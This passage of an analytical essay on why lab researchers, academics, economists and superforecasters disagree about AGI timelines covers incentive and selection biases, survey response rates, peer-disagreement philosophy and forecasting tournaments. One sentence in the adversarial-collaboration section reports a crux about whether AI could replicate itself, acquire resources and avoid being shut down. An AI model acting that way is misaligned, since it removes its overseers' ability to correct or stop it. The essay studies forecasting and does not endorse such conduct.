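The 9% would already be enough with the highest estimate. If Claude had only doubled productivity, the increase would be about 4% per point, too little in every row. Research effort has probably also grown faster since companies began using coding agents, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough, and it's hard to conclude much from it except that the answer could be yes or no.

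Even a real acceleration could stop early. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. AI might write experiments much faster than people but still have to wait for computers to run them. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements help only large models, so they are of little use unless computing power keeps growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the delay before a better model makes researchers more productive, which would slow self-improvement even if each round produced a large gain.

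Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI could improve quickly at the tasks that speed up AI research without improving as much at managing people or running a business. LEAP's definition of AGI requires broad capabilities, so a lab researcher could be right that AI research is accelerating and still be wrong that AGI is close.

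An economist who shows that the feedback loop is too weak to produce a self-sustaining acceleration has ruled out only one way for AGI to arrive soon. It could still do so through ordinary progress, because companies can keep improving models by spending more.

Superforecasters have been more doubtful than experts about a large speed-up. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%.

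Economists can work out which quantities matter in this dispute, but AI companies have most of the measurements. Even an economist with the right model therefore has to guess the inputs, and a plausible change in one of them can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They ask companies to publish that figure, along with how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A lab researcher who knows these numbers could still misjudge what they imply if they have never thought about diminishing returns.

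## Incentives and selection as sources of bias in each group

Someone with excellent evidence about AGI can still misread it if they want one answer to be true. Kelly requires epistemic peers to be equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias, but he doesn't require them to have no biases. A lab researcher whose forecasts run three years too early could therefore be as free from bias as an academic whose forecasts run three years too late.

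### The case against lab researchers

The usual argument for discounting lab researchers' timelines goes roughly like this:

1. Lab researchers own equity in their employers, which is worth more if AGI is coming soon.
2. Many of them took the job because they already expected AGI soon.
3. They work among people who expect the same.
4. Each of these facts makes their forecasts earlier, whatever the evidence shows.
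5. So their forecasts would be early even if the evidence were neutral.

The argument about financial incentives applies best to executives. Investors may care what a chief executive predicts for 2028, but no company's value depends on one engineer's survey answer. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. Researchers who own equity also have a reason to forecast accurately, because if they believe their employer's hype, they may hold on to overpriced shares.

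Money could still affect what researchers sincerely believe, since people like to think their shares will be worth a fortune. But researchers also see dangers in AGI. Of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Someone who fears AGI may be tempted to believe it is far away.

The premises about recruitment and colleagues are better supported. Lab staff told Field et al. that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company described regular internal discussions of AI improving itself, and one said that leaders encourage these discussions. However, colleagues may agree because they have seen the same results, which wouldn't be a bias.

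The argument also doesn't establish how large the bias is. Its conclusion would hold whether forecasts were six months or 20 years too early, but only the larger error could explain the gap between company leaders' dates and the median expert's.

### How to tell the biases apart

Equity, recruitment and colleagues could make forecasts early in different ways, and each would leave different evidence.

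| Source of bias | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted reporting | Researchers give earlier dates than they believe | Their public dates are earlier than their anonymous forecasts or private bets |
| Distorted belief | Money or colleagues lead researchers to expect AGI too soon | The same person's forecast changes when they join, leave or sell their shares, without new evidence |
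| Self-selection | People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join | Researchers' forecasts from before they joined are earlier than those of similar people who went elsewhere |

An anonymous survey can remove most distorted reporting, but not distorted beliefs or self-selection. Measuring those would require questioning the same researchers before, during and after their time at a company, and no such study seems to be public.

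FRI combines the forecasts of its LEAP panelists and pays them the same whether they expect AGI early or late, so they have little reason to exaggerate. Industry staff on the panel gave much the same forecasts as the other panelists, which is some indirect evidence against a large bias across the whole industry. But the panel includes too few people from the leading companies to show much about lab researchers.

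### Selection without dishonesty

Self-selection can bias a group even if no individual in it is biased. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that if forecasters are unbiased but make random errors, and only the most optimistic enter a field, the field will be too optimistic.

The effect can be large. Suppose a class of AI students guess how long AGI will take. Their guesses average 25 years, which happens to be correct, with a standard deviation of 10 years and a normal distribution. If the most optimistic fifth go to work on AGI, their average guess is

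25 − 10 × 1.4 = 11 years

These students are 14 years too early on average before anyone has paid them or introduced them to a colleague.

Evidence should shrink this error over time. If the students later learn enough about AI that their original guess counts for only a quarter of their forecast, the gap between them and their old classmates falls from 14 years to 3.5. Self-selection therefore explains disagreement better among people who have seen little evidence than among people who have watched AI develop for a decade, unless the second group has read the evidence selectively.

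AI Impacts also compared predictions made since 2000, using a collection from about 2015. The median date for human-level AI was 2033 among researchers working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers ranged from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least 60 years among the least optimistic.

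Most of those predictions are older than OpenAI and Anthropic, so equity in those companies can't explain them. The futurists' early date also suggests that people can expect AGI soon without having a job building it. Self-selection would explain both facts, although AI Impacts notes that the groups may have had different information.

This is old and rather weak evidence. People made the predictions over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had to convert loosely worded statements into dates. A separate survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

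### Researchers who have left

Comparing current and former lab staff could show whether working at a company affects people's forecasts. Field and colleagues' interviewees included seven current staff, four former staff and nine academics. Most current staff saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. Former staff had mixed views, and academics were more likely to see fundamental obstacles.

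This pattern fits the idea that employment makes people too optimistic. But former staff may have missed recent results, or may have left because they were already more sceptical. The sample is also tiny. Even if all seven current staff had seen a clear path and two of the four former staff had not, chance alone would produce that split about 11% of the time (6/55).

Field and colleagues also used Claude, which Anthropic makes, to classify what people said about the path ahead. There is no particular reason to think that Claude favoured Anthropic's employees, but human coders would have been a useful check. The question was about obstacles rather than dates, so two people who both saw a clear path could have disagreed by a decade about how long it would take.

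One former lab researcher gave a non-financial reason for insiders' confidence. He said people inside the labs remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and the arguments for an imminent slowdown that "just turned out to be false". He still found this persuasive after leaving. The argument is reasonable, though people may remember failed sceptical predictions better than failed optimistic ones.

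Researchers who leave a company often keep their vested equity, so they still have a financial interest in it. People who were willing to give up their equity are a better test of whether that interest biases forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. OpenAI later let him keep it. In 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years.

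Kokotajlo's case is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that AGI was close, because he may already have had short timelines when he joined OpenAI. People who resign in protest at the dangers of AGI are also likely to be those who expect it soonest. Someone who leaves because progress seems disappointing has less reason to say so publicly.

### Warnings from current staff

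On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government. The letter requested an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The number of signatories soon rose from 1,134, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

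The letter looks like evidence that lab staff aren't distorting the timelines they report. If they privately thought AGI was decades away and were claiming otherwise to raise the value of their shares, it would be odd for so many of them to ask for ways to slow their own companies down.

But signing may not have been much of a sacrifice. Fortune (2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. An international arrangement would also restrain competitors, so it would set a leading company back much less than slowing down alone, and could even protect its lead.

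OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed the letter seem to have been agreeing with their employers. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

Warnings can also advertise a product. The letter states that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", which could worry an investor or persuade them to buy shares.

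Some employees may still have thought that signing was risky. On the day the list was published, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous, according to a copy made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They may have had other reasons for wanting privacy, but they gained no publicity from signing.

An earlier letter was more clearly against the companies' interests. In 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Six of the 13 were anonymous. If such agreements are common, outsiders hear only some of what lab staff think. The agreements could hide disappointing results as well as alarming ones, so it is unclear whether they bias public forecasts toward earlier or later dates.

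The 2026 letter is decent evidence that many lab staff sincerely expect AI to become very powerful. It doesn't give a date for AGI, and it can't show whether the signatories' beliefs come from evidence, their colleagues or the optimism that led them to apply for their jobs.

### Biases in the other groups

Superforecasters earned their title partly by being accurate on questions where little changed. Selecting forecasters this way can favour people who are slow to expect change, even if they are no better than others at recognising when it is coming.

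Suppose a cautious forecaster gives every possible change a 10% chance and a bolder one gives it 30%. If changes happen on 10% of questions, the cautious forecaster's average Brier score is 0.09 and the bolder one's is 0.13. Lower scores are better, so a tournament on these questions would select the cautious forecaster. But on a subject where changes happen 40% of the time, the bolder forecaster would do better, scoring 0.25 to the cautious one's 0.33.

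Superforecasters' low 2022 forecasts of AI progress fit a general bias towards the status quo. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that by spring 2026 their median year for AGI was earlier than the experts', so any such bias is not strong enough to keep them predicting later dates than the experts.

Academics' incentives mostly encourage later AGI forecasts. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher recalled that people in academia feared losing funding over such topics.

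These pressures may distort what academics say more than what they believe. If so, academics should give earlier dates in anonymous surveys than in public. The median forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047 for machines doing every task, which is consistent with this, although many respondents weren't academics.

Academics can also lose standing by missing a major shift, particularly if students and funding move to the new methods. Researchers who have spent their careers on an older method have a reason to doubt the new one, but the need for grants gives some researchers a reason to say that AI is about to change everything. The overall direction of academics' bias is therefore less certain than the fear of ridicule suggests. The professor who described academia's sceptical culture also saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student.

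Economists train on data about past technologies, so they may be too quick to treat AI as just another technology. The survey by Karger and colleagues showed respondents past growth figures, which could have reinforced this habit, but every group saw them. The median forecast for annual US growth in the years to 2030 was 2.5% among economists, AI experts and superforecasters, and 2.4% among the general public. If seeing the figures lowered forecasts, it seems to have lowered them in every group.

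The economists' forecast was also higher than almost all the government and private-sector projections that Karger and colleagues collected. It departs slightly from recent history, but it is not what one would expect from people who simply extend the past. These are forecasts of growth, however, and an economist who is biased about how AI will affect output may not be biased about when a company will build AGI.

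### Who answers the surveys

Surveys can add selection bias, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Response rates vary widely between the groups.

| Survey | Group | Invited | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Economists and AI experts | 4,866 | 147 | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 70% |
| LEAP | Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |
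| Field and colleagues | AI researchers | 182 | 25 | 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

When few people respond to a survey, a difference of a few percentage points between groups' response rates can have a large effect on the results, although a low response rate doesn't prove that the sample is biased. Suppose half of the invited experts expect AGI by 2040. If 4% of them respond and 2% of the others do, the overall response rate is 3%, but two thirds of respondents expect AGI by 2040. Now suppose half of the invited superforecasters expect AGI by 2040. If 80% of them respond and 60% of the others do, the overall response rate is 70%, and only 57% of respondents expect AGI by 2040.

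The superforecaster samples therefore represent the people invited much better than the expert samples do. But they may not represent all superforecasters, since Karger and colleagues recruited theirs through existing connections.

Murphy and colleagues measured some of the differences in who responded to LEAP. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who responded. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. These figures imply that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other experts, and that lab employees were about 40% as likely to respond as experts who worked elsewhere.

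The two imbalances may bias LEAP's forecasts in opposite directions. People in the effective altruism category, which includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, probably expect AGI sooner than the average expert, and lab employees presumably do too. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the makeup of the group they had invited, and the overall results barely changed.

Reweighting can't correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents within a category. If the lab employees with the shortest timelines were too busy to fill in a survey, giving more weight to their less busy colleagues won't recover their views. Reweighting also can't make up for a group that is almost absent from the sample. Karger and colleagues set out to recruit 50 well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, and ended up with two.

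AI Impacts tries to reduce self-selection by describing the topic only in general terms in its invitations, so that people are less able to decide whether to take part based on their views about AGI. It contrasts its 2023 response rate with the 4% rate of a larger survey of researchers. Paying people may not help much, since offering $100 in an earlier year seemed, if anything, to lower the response rate.

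### What a biased forecast is still worth

Showing that a belief comes from bias doesn't show that it is false. A researcher could expect AGI by 2030 only because her friends do, and AGI could still arrive in 2029. Her bias gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on her forecast, but it doesn't justify believing the opposite.

A prediction is weaker evidence the more likely the forecaster would have been to make it if it were false. Suppose an outsider gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, and an unbiased forecaster would predict AGI by then 70% of the time if it is coming and 30% of the time if it isn't. If she predicts it, the outsider's estimate should rise to about 61%. A lab researcher with a strong bias toward early dates might predict it 95% of the time if it is coming and 80% of the time if it isn't, so her prediction should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 44%.

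If the same lab researcher says that AGI will not arrive by 2035, the outsider's probability that it will should fall to about 14%. She would say this only 5% of the time if AGI were coming by then, and 20% if it weren't. People's forecasts are most informative when they go against their bias, as long as they aren't just trying to look independent.

Outsiders can also correct a bias if they know its direction and rough size. If lab researchers' dates are five years too early on average, moving them later by less than ten years will reduce the average error. 80,000 Hours thinks progress will probably be slower than company leaders expect, but "maybe only by a few years". Adding three years to a forecast that is five years too early would cut the squared bias from 25 to 4, while adding 20 years, to match LEAP's median, would raise it to 225.

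A well-informed forecaster can still be useful after a correction for bias, as with the insider whose two-year bias was easier to remove than an outsider's lack of evidence. Correction works best when the bias is consistent. If some lab researchers' forecasts are ten years too early and others aren't early at all, a five-year correction will be wrong for almost all of them, even if it improves the group's average. Some researchers may also have already allowed for their own optimism, and correcting for it again would make their forecasts too late.

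A fixed correction can't remove a bias that has changed what a person notices. If a researcher dismisses every failed experiment as a bug, an outsider can't recover the lost evidence by adding years to her forecast. The best way to check for this would be to collect lab staff's anonymous forecasts of next year's results and score them. If the forecasts were consistently too early, outsiders could correct for the measured bias, at least in short-range forecasts. If the errors were large but went in both directions, the problem would be the staff's evidence or judgement, and correcting for optimism wouldn't fix it.

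## Whether peerhood can be judged independently of the dispute

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 may take a forecast of 2050 as proof of poor judgement, and the person who made that forecast may think the same of them. If this reasoning is allowed, nobody can regard anyone who disagrees with them about AGI timelines as a peer.

The problem arises whenever two forecasters give different probabilities. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who gives an event probability p expects a forecast of q to score (q − p)² worse than her own. Suppose a lab researcher gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and an economist gives 20%. By her own probability, the researcher expects to score 0.24 and the economist to score 0.40. By his, the economist expects to score 0.16 and the researcher to score 0.32. Each must expect the other to be less accurate, however good the other's record is, unless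 they compare themselves on some basis other than their own probabilities for the event.

### Setting aside the disputed reasoning

Christensen's Independence principle requires people to judge the other person without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* (Martin, 2020) applies it to the restaurant bill case, in which two friends split $86 and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The friend who got $43 can't argue that the other must be bad at sums because half of 86 is 43, since the other could start from $45 and dismiss her just as easily.

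In another version, her friend says that each share is $450. Christensen thinks she can dismiss his answer, because common sense rules out a share larger than the whole bill, and she didn't rely on common sense to do the division. AGI forecasts sometimes fail a similar test. Someone who gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045 has made a mistake that anyone can see without a view about AI.

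Some philosophers, including Richard Foley and Ernest Sosa, reject Independence. They argue that if I have good reasons for a belief, those are also good reasons to think anyone who denies it is wrong. Martin replies that believing something now doesn't commit a person to trusting themselves in general. Most adults, for example, don't much trust the opinions they had as teenagers.

Foley and Sosa are partly right, because disagreement is some evidence that the other person judges badly. Suppose the researcher gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2035. She thinks the economist is equally likely to be a good judge, who gets such questions right 80% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. He then predicts that AGI won't arrive by 2035. A poor judge would say this 50% of the time and a good one 38% (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), so she should raise her probability that he is a poor judge from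 50% to 57%. But she should also lower her forecast from 70% to 56%.

If she had started at 99%, she would now think him 71% likely to be a poor judge, and her forecast would fall only to 98%. The more overconfident she is, the more easily she can dismiss the people who might correct her. Independence prevents this by not letting her use her 99% to judge him, since it comes from her own reasoning about AGI.

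### Elga's allied questions

Elga argues that Independence often leaves people with no way to count each other as peers. Simpson quotes his example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about many related moral and political questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion. Elga says that if Ann sets aside all these questions, "there is no fact of the matter about Ann's opinion of Beth", because she has too little left to judge Beth by.

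An argument of this kind about AGI timelines would run as follows:

1. When AGI will arrive depends on allied questions, such as whether current methods are good enough, whether AI research will speed itself up and whether past technologies are a good guide.
2. People who disagree about the date usually disagree about the allied questions too.
3. A forecaster may use her views on the allied questions to judge other people's reliability.
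4. If she sets those views aside as well, she has too little left to judge whether anyone is her peer.
5. So forecasters with very different dates won't count each other as peers, and neither has to move towards the other.

If two forecasters disagree about all three allied questions and each is 80% sure of each of their own answers, each expects to get 2.4 right and the other to get 0.6 right. Each therefore seems to have a reason to ignore the other.

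People's views on AGI timelines are less closely tied to their views on related questions than is the case in politics. In the Cybernews poll, many AI researchers thought AGI needed a breakthrough and still expected it within five years. The economists and AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave similar chances of rapid AI progress but disagreed about its effect on growth. Two people with different AGI timelines may therefore agree on enough other questions to judge whether they are peers.

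It is also doubtful that a forecaster may use the allied questions in this way. Ann's views on gun control are not among her reasons for her view on abortion. But if a forecaster expects AGI in 2028 because she thinks AI will speed up its own development, that belief is part of her reasoning on the disputed question. Independence should therefore exclude it, just as it excludes the division in the restaurant case.

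Simpson thinks there would still be something to judge by. He takes some friends' religious views more seriously than others' because many conversations have shown him that these friends are thoughtful and well informed. Such qualities carry over from one subject to another, at least to some extent. AGI forecasters also have an advantage over Ann and Beth, because some of the allied questions have measurable answers. METR's staff, for example, hadn't expected Anthropic's progress to accelerate much, but changed their minds when they saw the data.

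Simpson mainly objects that Elga's view licenses dogmatism. On that view, a lab researcher who expects AGI in 2028 would have to reconsider when a colleague said 2031, because they agree about nearly everything else. But she could ignore an economist who said 2050, because they agree about so little. Simpson calls this "back to front", since only an outsider is likely to point out an error that all her colleagues share.

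### Peers until proven otherwise

Simpson would instead treat people as peers by default. He thinks a person may hold firm only if they can identify some advantage over their opponent without assuming that their own answer to the disputed question is right. Like King, he thinks it isn't enough to show that the two are probably unequal. If Elga is right that Ann cannot compare herself with Beth, Simpson thinks Ann should be agnostic about which of them is better placed and move towards the middle.

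Private evidence can be an advantage of this kind, as it was for Holmes in King's example of the two detectives. But a lab researcher who has seen an important unpublished result needs a good independent reason to think it decisive, because the economist also knows things the researcher doesn't.

Martin objects that default peerhood skips the assessment that makes a disagreement informative. Everyone already knows that they could be wrong, he argues, so hearing that a complete stranger disagrees adds nothing until they have some idea of how reliable the stranger is. When no assessment is possible, a person's chance of being right is indeterminate. They then have no reason to become less confident because of the disagreement, or more confident because they can't call the stranger a peer.

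Martin also thinks that no assessment is completely impartial. Suppose one friend does the restaurant sum carefully on a phone and the other does it quickly in their head. The first can say that the second wasn't thorough, and the second can reply that such an easy sum doesn't require care. In the dispute over AGI, superforecasters and lab researchers likewise each prefer the standard by which they do best. A superforecaster can point to a tournament record, and a lab researcher can reply that elections and border clashes have little to do with machine learning. If the researcher points to her years of training models, the superforecaster can reply that technical experts are often poor forecasters.

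Simpson and Martin disagree most about total strangers, and the four groups aren't strangers to each other. They have published forecasts, explained their reasons and, in some cases, had their predictions scored. With that much information, the starting assumption matters less than the choice of standard. Martin shows that every standard rests on assumptions, but the groups share some of them. The researcher and the superforecaster would probably agree that giving inconsistent probabilities is a mistake, and that a long record of forecasting AI correctly would count in someone's favour.

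### Priors and reference classes

Two forecasters who share all their evidence may still have different priors, the probabilities they give an event before considering the evidence specific to it. People often base a prior on a reference class, a set of past cases they treat as similar. Laplace's rule gave about a 25% chance of AGI by 2050 when the count of years without AGI began in 1956, and about 62% when it began in 2012.

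This choice of comparison depends partly on evidence and partly on competence. In a 2023 FRI study, one participant changed a forecast of catastrophe from AI after learning more about how often other species died out once humans arrived. A careless forecaster may use the first comparison that comes to mind. It is less clear how to classify a disagreement between two careful people who know the same history but differ on whether 1956 or 2012 is the better starting point.

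If Christensen is right that a body of evidence supports only one best answer, then when two forecasters disagree on the same evidence, at least one must have made a mistake. Biro and Lampert, in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, go further and argue that strict peers can't disagree. If two people have identical evidence and equal abilities, and use those abilities equally well, nothing could lead them to different conclusions. On this account, forecasters who keep different priors aren't strict peers. But this doesn't show whose prior is better, so it gives neither forecaster a reason to hold firm.

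Other philosophers think equally rational people can differ. Simpson quotes Gideon Rosen, who points out that a jury can divide over the same evidence without anyone being unreasonable. Simpson also cites Graham Oppy's suggestion that people with limited memories could disagree because they came across the evidence in a different order. So an academic who lived through decades of failed promises about AI might read the same new result differently from a researcher who started work after ChatGPT.

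Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same priors can't continue to disagree once their probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them, even if they don't exchange their evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains this theorem and notes that many people doubt the assumption of identical priors, so the theorem doesn't show that real forecasters who disagree are irrational.

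Different priors can't explain a lasting disagreement by themselves if strong evidence keeps arriving. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that current methods are good enough for AGI and another gives 20%. Both see a result that is eight times as likely if the methods are good enough as if they aren't. They move to 97% and 67%, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 30. After another such result they are at 99.6% and 94%. They can stay far apart only if the evidence is weak or they disagree about what it means.

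Someone with no opinion about the priors may judge the two forecasters equally likely to be accurate, and so regard them as peers even if neither forecaster can regard the other as one.

### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested twice whether argument brings forecasters' estimates closer together. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), it paid people for persuading others as well as for accuracy. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

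The participants may not have argued enough for this to be a good test. In comments under the announcement, one participant says that feedback from his team, about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubts that comment threads suit such complex topics, and a third wonders whether strong team identities made people stubborn. A reader adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and didn't have enough time to absorb them.

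### Eight weeks of closer argument

FRI designed its second study partly to answer these criticisms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

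The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. FRI defined a crux as a question whose answer would change people's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. These questions would usually resolve by 2030. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made forecasts on the most promising.

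| Question | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| A year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

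Even the small convergence had little to do with argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle either. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side had put them. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But the two sides engaged with each other far more than most people who disagree about AGI do.

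The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If the group found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would barely change and the concerned participant's would rise to 30.5%. If it didn't, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. FRI calculates that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

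Another crux was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. On average, this crux would push the sides apart. If the researchers did so, the median concerned participant would go from 25% down to 6%. If they didn't, which both sides thought much more likely, the concerned median would rise to about 32%. The median sceptic would stay at 0.1% either way. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. So both groups planned to learn mostly from people like themselves, as Elga's argument predicts, though the concerned group would also have given superforecasters some weight.

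Participants in other adversarial collaborations don't often change sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

### What carries over to timelines

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed about catastrophe, so their failure to converge on that question doesn't show that people who disagree about AGI dates would also fail to. The two sides already agreed on the question closest to AGI, which was whether AI would outperform people in nearly all cognitive work by 2100. But two people who both say 90% by 2100 could still disagree widely about the date, with medians of 2030 and 2070.

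Much of the dispute about risk was about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group gave a set of very bad outcomes from AI a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave it 30%. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, or thought that AI would need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm. One wrote that AGI was much harder than experts thought. A concerned participant in effect replied that AI was becoming ten times as efficient every two years, and that extra spending added another factor of ten.

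The differences in method should carry over more directly to AGI timelines. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on. The case for AGI by 2028 often includes such an argument, in which AI automates research, the research improves AI and the cycle continues. Someone who distrusts these arguments will probably discount this one, however clearly a lab researcher explains it.

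New AI results seem to have changed people's minds about timelines more than debate has. In the XPT's debates about when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, superforecasters came to agree more with one another, while AI specialists came to disagree more. Between 2022 and 2026, when new models did things that most superforecasters had thought unlikely, their AGI dates moved close to the experts'. The comparison is imperfect because people also had four more years to think.

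### Neutral ground

A test can be fair to both sides if they accept it before they know the result and neither controls the outcome. The most obvious test is whether AGI arrives by the date the first forecaster gave but, as with the Bostrom question, its failure to arrive would settle little. If she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and the other forecaster gives it 5%, its failure to arrive by then favours him by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 / 0.50).

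They could learn more from a set of smaller questions. If one side gives each event a 60% chance and the other gives 20%, about eight or nine independent questions should be enough to favour the more accurate side by 20 to 1. Scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so the questions would have to cover different things. The set should include the allied questions, where the two sides' reasons differ. The tests in this table are only illustrations.

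| Allied question | A test both sides might accept | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Are current methods good enough? | AI's success rate on new, month-long jobs that outsiders choose and grade | Companies train on similar jobs |
| Will AI research speed itself up? | An outside team's measure of progress across all developers, allowing for spending | Companies refuse access to their data |
| Are past technologies a good guide? | Official statistics on how quickly firms adopt AI | Slow firms look the same as poor AI |

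Lab researchers have some influence over the first two outcomes, because their employers decide what to train, release and disclose. A vote by the forecasters themselves, like the one that settles LEAP's AGI question, isn't neutral either. Most of the 38 XPT questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored avoided both problems, because they depended on things like energy costs and published test results.

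A question can be a good test of judgement without being a crux. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that governments would require testing of AI models before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. The answer will show which group understood AI policy better, but the median member of each group said it would not change their estimate of the risk from AI.

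The two sides would therefore also have to agree in advance on how much a result should count. FRI leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030. Forecasters who disagree about AGI could at least write down the date they would give after each possible result. If someone who forecasts 2050 would keep that date whatever happened before 2030, no test in that period could bring the two sides' forecasts together, and both sides would know this before spending 80 hours debating.
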